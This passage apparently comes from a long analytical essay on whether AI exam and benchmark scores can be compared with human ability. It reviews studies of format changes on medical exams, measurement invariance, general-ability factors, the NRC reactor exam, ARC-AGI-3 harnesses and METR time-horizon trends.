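Lasik and colleagues also studied how much depends on the multiple-choice format. They collected 38,431 questions, each with five options, from Polish exams in medicine, dentistry, pharmacy and laboratory diagnostics, and gave them to 21 models. They then altered 68% of the questions in one of four ways:

- Where each option had named a set of numbered statements, the model now had to list the true statements itself.
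- Where some options had read "answers C and D are correct", they removed those options and asked for every correct answer.
- They replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct".
- They removed the options altogether and had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mark the written answers.

Across the first three changes, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77% on the original questions to 47% on the altered ones, and Llama 3.3 70B from 67% to 23%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers to the questions without options and marked 63% of Qwen3.5-122B's correct. Its grades agreed substantially but not completely with those of medical experts. Lasik and colleagues conclude that ordinary multiple-choice scores don't reliably reflect medical competence.

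The altered questions are harder for anyone, which by itself explains part of that fall. A doctor who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, will judge all five statements in a question correctly only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). She could do far better if given options to choose from, because one or two confident judgements would rule out most of them. To show that the format matters more to models than to doctors, researchers would have to give doctors the altered questions too.

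MediPhi, a small medical model, was the only model that improved, by about four points on the Polish exams. Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to its habit of picking "None of the answers is correct", which happened to earn points on the new questions.

Their comparison of prompts gives clearer evidence that invariance fails. An earlier version of the benchmark included a sample answer in the instructions to show the format, and models tended to repeat it. Lasik and colleagues used a plainer instruction and restricted the model's output to valid answers. The average score of Meditron3-70B, another medical model, rose from 17%, which is worse than guessing, to 56%. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 43% to 63%. A doctor would be very unlikely to lose 39 points because the exam instructions included a sample answer. This failure also made the models look worse than they were, like the chatbot in the last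 row of the invented example.

Stronger models seem to be less affected by such changes. The change of prompt moved Qwen3.5-122B's score by less than a point. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a test by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in which changes to an MBA exam question misled ChatGPT but wouldn't mislead a person. A reader who repeated her test with GPT-4 reported that it answered correctly every time. But the best model in the Polish study still lost about 30 points when the question format changed. Lasik and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, so we don't know how those would have done.

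### Tests made for people and tests made for AI

In a paper first posted in July 2025, Sühr and colleagues object to giving human tests to AI. They compare it to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. In their view, an LLM's score on a human test is meaningful only after someone has re-established what the test measures in LLMs. The loadings estimated from people may not hold for models, and the ability itself may not exist in them in the same form.

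Their main evidence comes from personality questionnaires. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's averages lie near the middle. Some items are reversed, so agreeing with them lowers the score instead of raising it. A model that gives the same reply to every item therefore also averages near the middle, and its profile looks human. Only the pattern of correlations between items would reveal the difference.

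Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then had them write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. Rephrasing the questionnaire items changed the answers little, but reversing the order of the options changed them more. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism, models with worse scores sometimes behaved better.

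These findings apply only partly to professional exams. A model's description of itself on a questionnaire can be false, whereas an exam question about drug interactions tests knowledge that a professional needs, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gives it. So a high exam score is at least direct evidence that a model can answer such questions. But Sühr and colleagues are right that the burden of proof is on anyone who assumes that the answers come with the same untested abilities in a model as in a person.

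Proving invariance would be difficult because the standard method compares loadings estimated from two samples, and it isn't clear what a representative sample of LLMs would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions will raise its average much more than training it on chemistry, but it would be odd to conclude that the model trained on law had become more intelligent.

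Sühr and colleagues propose tests designed for AI instead. Bean and colleagues' review, published in November 2025, suggests that many benchmarks already made for LLMs have problems of their own. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. The main counts were:

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 papers |
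|---|---|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) covered concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". About 12% of the benchmarks drew their questions only from data that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing problems from a maths exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles large numbers.

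The counts record what authors reported, and a benchmark can measure the right thing even if its authors never demonstrated it. The reviewers also agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect) on 46 papers that two of them read. The review is not evidence against the professional exams themselves, but it does mean that researchers can't settle step 2 by pointing to high scores on other benchmarks, because those scores often need the same kind of validation.

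### Is there a general ability behind the scores?

The best evidence for step 2 is that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. The same pattern in people led psychologists to propose a general factor of intelligence, *g*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2025 Oxford master's thesis by Kearns, reviews earlier attempts to find a similar factor in LLMs. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tests across 29 models. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 across 591 models. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in their results, and they called it "Artificial General Ability".

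Ilić and Gignac first tried to fit a standard theory of human abilities, with separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge, but it didn't match the data. Like people, AI models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but their abilities don't divide into the same factors.

Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a measure of model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so whatever their scores have in common may just reflect the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. He analyzed results for 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of puzzles that range from tracking shuffled objects to spotting sarcasm. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Size accounted for about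 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two stages. Size influences several capabilities, each of which also varies for other reasons, and the capabilities then determine the scores, with an error for each test:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = loading × capability + error

The transformation lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, flattening out near chance and near a perfect score. With this transformation, three sizeable factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, with reasoning steps and common sense, and with keeping track of several steps at once. The third appears mainly in the largest models.

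To test his model, Kearns left out each of the 19 sets in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of AI models on the missing set to learn how it related to the capabilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for a rival method that also extracts common components but doesn't account for measurement error. Kearns's model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 sets. The difference in average error wasn't statistically significant, and roughly 70% of it came from a single set, about ordering events in time.

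Kearns concludes that the general factor is "illusory", but his own results don't quite support this. When he adjusted for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so three-quarters of it remained. When he fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, the dominant factor still split into shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to be due mostly to the curve. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.561, three times that of his statistical model, so the scores evidently contain a good deal of information about an AI model besides its size.

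Size and ability also may not be competing explanations. If adding parameters makes a model better at many different tasks, then size is a cause of general ability, and a factor that tracks size could also be tracking ability. The amount and quality of training data may account for much of the rest. The correlations can't show how far the ability extends, because all 19 sets consist of multiple-choice puzzles. A model could be good at a wide range of those and still be poor at a lawyer's or a doctor's work.

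Medical questions provide a test closer to the professions. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 models 1,100 questions, 100 on each of 11 topics from the US medical licensing exam. They used item response theory, a relative of the latent factor model for questions that are simply right or wrong. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

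where θ is the model's ability on the topic, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%.

They first removed questions that didn't fit a single ability within their topic, which left 645 of the 1,100. Communication skills had the worst fit, with only 31 of 100 questions kept. They then estimated a and b from 57 of the models. For the other 14, they estimated ability from 80% of the questions and predicted the answers to the rest, and 83.3% of these predictions were correct. Removing questions made little difference to the accuracy, which was 81.2% with all the questions included.

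Luo and colleagues then compared their ranking of the models with those from other medical benchmarks, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
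|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences on medical questions | 36 | 0.59 | 80% |
| Medical safety | 14 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Writing clinical notes | 14 | 0.32 | 66% |
| Summarising notes | 14 | −0.28 | 36% |

The last two correlations could be due to chance, but the pattern fits the idea that exam questions measure something real but limited. The ranking from exam questions predicts fairly well which model will give better answers to other medical questions, but predicts less well, or not at all, which will be better at doctors' everyday paperwork. Plain percentages of correct answers gave almost the same results as the more elaborate method.

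This kind of evidence avoids the dispute over invariance, because it compares models only with other models. An exam can be a fair guide to which of two chatbots is better even if the same score means something different in a person. Step 2 requires more, because it extends conclusions about professional ability from people to machines.

### A licensing exam for reactor operators

If exam scores reflect a general ability, a model should also do well in professions about which it has read little. Nuclear engineering offers a way to test this. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, argue that the web has plenty of material on law and medicine, whereas much of what reactor operators need to know is in manuals and procedures that are private or hard to find. They tested Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with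 31 billion parameters, on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exam in engineering fundamentals. They used 697 questions from the 14 exams set in March from 2015 to 2021, one a year for each of the two main reactor types. Each question has four options, and a candidate needs 80% to pass.

As released, the model got 52% right and failed every paper. Giving it relevant passages from official handbooks raised its score to between 62% and 65%, but it still failed them all. Hwang and colleagues then trained it further on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, with explanations written by a stronger model, after removing every question whose text matched one in the test. After this training it scored 76% and passed four papers. With both the extra training and the handbooks, it scored 79.77% and passed eight. The researchers note that nobody would call a person who passed eight of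 fourteen papers reliably qualified.

The poor initial score fits the view that chatbots pass the bar exam because they were trained on so much law, but it doesn't establish it. Hwang and colleagues tested only one model, small enough to run on a single workstation, and a frontier model might have passed without any help. They didn't give Gemma a bar or medical exam for comparison. They also assumed that the material is scarce in training data, but the NRC's question banks, the source of most of the exam questions, are public. If Gemma's original training included those question banks, they did little to improve its score.

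Of the 697 questions, 136 include a diagram or graph. Without the handbooks, the extra training raised the score on text-only questions from 47% to 78%, while the score on questions with images went from 71% to 65%. That small fall could be chance, but a student whose marks on written thermodynamics questions rose by 31 points would surely do somewhat better on the ones with diagrams too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two groups of questions cover different topics and Hwang and colleagues had left the part of the model that processes images unchanged. It still suggests that the training improved performance on one form of question more than it improved a general understanding of reactors.

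One of the exam papers gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On the March 2015 paper for boiling water reactors, the original model scored about 4 points below its average for that reactor type, and the trained model with handbooks scored 11 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to topics that the training questions hardly covered. A score on a single 50-question paper can easily be 11 points off by chance, so this result is at most suggestive.

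Even for human candidates, the NRC doesn't treat a pass on the engineering fundamentals exam as proof that someone can run a reactor. That exam doesn't cover emergency procedures or the rules of a particular plant, and prospective operators must also pass a site-specific written exam and an operating test.

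## Whether people and machines can be placed on one scale

Step 3 of the argument, that AI will surpass people across cognitive work by about 2050, needs a scale that can measure both. Exam marks can't provide it, because the same mark can reflect different abilities in a person and a chatbot. Researchers have proposed several alternatives. The most ambitious is a mathematical formula that would in principle rank a person, a chess computer and a thermostat. The others measure how closely a machine matches people.

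### A scale for every possible agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared more than a dozen definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts. An environment is anything that responds to its actions and rewards some of them, such as a game, an exam or a job. An agent π then has the score

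Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

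The weights give specialists very low scores. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 500 bits. A machine that plays perfect chess and fails at everything else scores 2^(−500), or practically zero. An agent that earns half the reward in a single 5-bit environment scores 0.5 × 2^(−5), or about 0.016. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

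Nobody can calculate the score. Finding K(μ) would mean running every shorter program to see whether it also describes the environment. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition rather than a test. Legg and Veness tried to estimate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but conceded that building a practical test from it isn't straightforward.

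Even a computable version would be a poor guide to who is better at cognitive work. A page of bar exam questions takes thousands of bits to describe, so legal practice would have almost no weight. The weights also depend on the programming language used for K. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter consider minor, but a change of 20 bits would alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

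Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score on their scale. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain deals with information from human senses, so some learning algorithms might do better overall. A machine could therefore surpass people on this scale and still be useless for legal work.

### Ten human abilities

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without drawing on research on human intelligence tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists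 built the theory from a century of correlations between people's test results.

Their framework has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, so an AI that reaches the standard in all of them scores 100%. For each narrow ability, they describe a task and give examples, many adapted from tests for people. Graders can use the best test of that task available at the time. To test long-term memory, for example, a user might ask a chatbot to recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation.

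| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total depends heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. GPT-5 earns 29 of 30 points on the first three, which are closest to what exams test, and 28 of 70 on the other seven. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scores zero on storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% and still have crippling amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability.

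Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a strong ability to make up for a missing one. A chatbot that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long transcript, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality. But people also keep notebooks and look things up, so it isn't obvious that a comparison should exclude such aids.

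*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the adapted tests may also lack measurement invariance, meaning they may not measure the same abilities in machines as in people, and that research on people can't settle whether they do. Ilić and Gignac didn't find the human pattern of abilities in LLMs, which gives some reason to doubt that the tests are invariant.

The top of the scale is also higher than the definition suggests. A score of 100% requires mastery of every ability tested, which a college graduate may not have. Hendrycks and colleagues report total scores for two models but not for a sample of educated adults. If the typical adult scored 80%, for example, a model could surpass most people well before reaching 100%.

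The project's website gives scores for the same two models, neither of which is still a frontier model. Meanwhile, people have continued to declare and dispute AGI without measuring it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions.

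### The OECD's levels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI in nine separate domains and does not combine the ratings into an overall score. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, published in 2025, presents ratings by OECD experts on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability in that domain. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024.

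| Domain | Level | What held AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited perception of social cues |
| Problem solving | 2 | Unreliable with problems in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | No intentions or self-assessment |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Poor judgement of its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No learning from experience in use |
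| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered or changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps, work alongside people |

No single system has this profile, whereas a person brings all nine abilities to a job at once. The 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while LLMs typically reach 2. The 2 for problem solving comes from planning software that is superhuman in a few narrow areas such as logistics.

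The scales' levels aren't equally spaced or comparable between domains. Every rating is a 2 or a 3 because the experts put what AI could already do at the bottom of each scale and what it couldn't do at the top. They disagreed about hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to invent facts. On one scale AI overcomes it only at level 5, while on another AI learns to evaluate its knowledge critically at level 3.

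Some level 5 descriptions on the OECD's scales exceed what any human can do. At that level, an AI can learn any language on the fly from small amounts of data on the language scale, and has unlimited memory on the social scale. On the problem-solving scale, structured problems like those on standard tests for people are only at level 1, and word problems from such tests are at level 3. Level 5 requires noticing and solving messy real-world problems that nobody has set out in advance.

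The OECD's *From PISA to AI* acknowledges that the ratings need to cover the systems of 2025 and promises an update for early 2026. The published levels are best read as a record of late 2024.

### Intelligence as learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to using skill as the measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. If two people with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Passing the bar exam is evidence of a chatbot's skill, but it is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much legal text the model was trained on.

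*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) replies that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence but probably not all of it. An experienced judge who learns slowly may still decide hard cases well. This matters for step 3, which is about performance, because employers will often care more about the result of a task than about how quickly the worker learned to do it.

Chollet turned his definition into a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the first, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover by trial and error what the moves do and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and most take people a few minutes.

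The foundation scores an AI by how many moves it needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each level,

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

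When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An AI would get about that score by finishing only the first level of every five-level game in three to four times as many moves as the human baseline. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

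A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The foundation regards 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because its Standard harness treats every company's models alike. Its Provider Adapter harness adds features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it when choosing a move. A long game generates more text than is useful to keep, so a model's success can depend on what the harness keeps. The Next Web (September 2026) made the same distinction in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

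Which figure to use depends on what counts as the test-taker. People's own memory counts toward their scores. It seems fair to treat OpenAI's features as part of the system if they help with any long task, but if engineers had tuned them to these games, the score would partly reflect the engineers' work. The foundation had seen this happen with an earlier harness, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. A score of 99.9% across all the private games is much harder to explain by that kind of tuning.

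The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is less demanding than it sounds. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is roughly the middle performer among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't count. An AI that scores 62.7% may therefore already do better than some of the people tested. It could reach that score by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the hardest.

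### Good at hard things, bad at easy ones

People and machines are harder to compare because they find different things difficult, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). A person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, so a few tests can tell us a lot about their abilities. LLMs can do well on one problem and fail at another that looks almost the same to a person, which researchers call jagged intelligence.

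One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. All the models they tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

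That result dates from 2025, and the models of late 2026 may not make the same mistake. Their success at advanced mathematics doesn't show that they have stopped making it, because a model with jagged abilities can solve hard problems and still fail easy ones. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with current models. The profile of GPT-5, which had full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, would also need to be repeated with current models.

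GPT-6 Astra's results are a more recent example. In September 2026 it solved nearly all of one of the hardest sets of mathematics problems ever given to AI, but with the Standard harness it fell short of the human baseline in games that members of the public learn in minutes. With OpenAI's context management, it almost exactly matched the baseline. The weakness may therefore have more to do with keeping track of a long game than with reasoning, which would fit Hendrycks and colleagues' account of models that need outside help with memory.

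According to the ARC Prize Foundation, reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a subject and a program can check their answers during training, as in mathematics and coding. They do worse where either is missing. Their dependence on checkable answers would help explain why exam questions suit LLMs so well. People also reason better about familiar subjects, so the foundation goes too far when it says that human reasoning, by contrast, isn't bound by knowledge of a subject.

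Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This finding is consistent with jaggedness because it compares models with one another, not with people. A newer model can beat an older one at both mathematics and memory while remaining far above people at mathematics and far below them at memory.

### Tests built to resist AI

Several groups have written tests that were meant to stay hard for AI. The best scores rose quickly anyway:

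| Test | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 38.3% (January 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, revised set) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026, Standard harness) |

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from hummingbird anatomy to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. According to the scores in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), OpenAI's o1 had the best result at launch, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview led a year later. Several generations of models have appeared since then.

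Scores started low partly because of how the organisers chose the questions. They tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. A question that a model gets right half the time had a good chance of being kept because the model happened to miss it. Another model of the same ability would then have scored higher on the finished exam, so some of the early rise in scores didn't require better models.

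Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The two scores in the table come from different versions of the test: the original set of 50 problems and the revised set of 43, which Epoch published in June 2026 as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If some of those errors were in the answers, they would have lowered the early models' scores, but hardly by enough to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

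A higher test score doesn't always show that AI has become more intelligent. AI systems did poorly on the first ARC-AGI test for about five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether this showed that o3 was intelligent or that the test was a limited measure of intelligence. Later evidence gave some support to the second explanation. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model used the tests' own code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. The foundation concluded that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model. It believes that frontier models may have trained on so many similar puzzles that they no longer needed to work out unfamiliar rules.

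In the Sydney article, published in January 2026, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that no such score brings AI closer to human intelligence. Their reasons are that benchmarks measure task performance and not intelligence, that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different, and that developers train their models to do well on leaderboards.

The objection that models were trained for the test has held up for the older ARC-AGI tests, but it explains less about the later results. ARC-AGI-3's private games were designed to differ from the public ones. Developers could still train models on large numbers of similar games, and the foundation accepts that this would raise scores, but a model that learns to play unfamiliar games has learned more than the answers to a test. So has a model that solves a mathematics problem every previous AI had failed to solve.

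Riemer and Peter also write that LLMs "don't really learn". Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with a good score on ARC-AGI-3, because a player can't win without working out the rules during the game. They may mean that the model keeps nothing it learned once the game is over, which is a real difference from people. But developers could remove that difference, so it can't show that machine intelligence will always be different in kind.

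Their first reason holds up best. They point out that a high bar exam score doesn't show that a model can counsel a nervous client or exercise judgement in an ambiguous situation. The later scores don't measure either ability, because all three tests in the table have definite answers or a definite way to win, and none involves a client.

### Is the comparison a mistake?

Riemer and Peter call it a category error to treat a high score as a sign that a machine has become more like a person. A calculator solves equations faster than anyone, but nobody concludes that it understands mathematics. Mitchell describes a related view among some scholars that LLMs are a social technology, like writing, libraries or markets, that gives people access to what others have learned. On this view, an AI can't be ranked against a person for intelligence any more than a library can.

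This is a good objection to claims about intelligence or understanding, but a weaker one to claims about performance. A calculator doesn't have to understand arithmetic to outperform an accountant at it, and firms no longer pay people to add columns of figures. An expert can judge which of two tax returns is more accurate without knowing whether a person or a machine prepared each one. Such comparisons don't require people and machines to share an underlying ability, as long as the work itself is what matters and both are held to the same standard.

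So a wide enough set of real tasks can turn "surpass" into a practical question, though it won't always have a single answer. Suppose an AI scores 95 in analysis and 40 in following a case over several months, while a lawyer scores 60 and 90. If analysis has weight w, the totals are equal when

95w + 40(1 − w) = 60w + 90(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.59. The AI is ahead if analysis makes up more than about 59% of the job, and the lawyer is ahead if it makes up less. Two firms with different work could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores. The weights stop mattering only if one side is better at everything.

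Unevenness also makes it harder to know when a set of tasks is wide enough. Surprises are likely on tasks an AI hasn't been tested on, so the sample has to be larger and closer to the job than it would for a person. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* moves toward this by comparing AI's ratings in the nine domains with what each occupation requires. It finds that AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. This comparison is more useful than one total for all cognitive work, but it is only as reliable as the ratings it uses.

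In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers the simpler standard of whether employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. Writing when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model, he thought AI clearly fell short. This standard usefully lets employers decide how much each ability counts, but their choices would also reflect things other than performance. A firm might hire an AI that does worse work because it costs less, or keep a person who does worse work because the law requires a qualified person's signature.

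## From present trends to mid-century

No scale covers all cognitive work, so nobody can plot the year in which AI passes people. Forecasters estimate a date for step 3 of the argument either by extending the past growth of something measurable, such as the length of task a model can complete, or by asking experts when they expect AI to reach a stated level and reporting the median answer. As of late 2026, the best-known trend, if it continues, leads to about 2028 to 2030, while the large expert surveys give dates between 2042 and 2050.

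### Measuring tasks in human time

The trend forecasters cite most comes from METR, a research nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed rating a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

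P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With β at 1, to take an illustrative value, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works on it. AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. The horizon also doesn't show how much AI's success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

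| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

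Every row except the last comes from METR (2026), which published the figures in January, before it corrected an error in its calculations. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Their interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, so few were hard enough to show where its limit was. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

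In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of that apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR uses. When it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. METR measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

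In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample. The sample affects the level of the time horizon more than its growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

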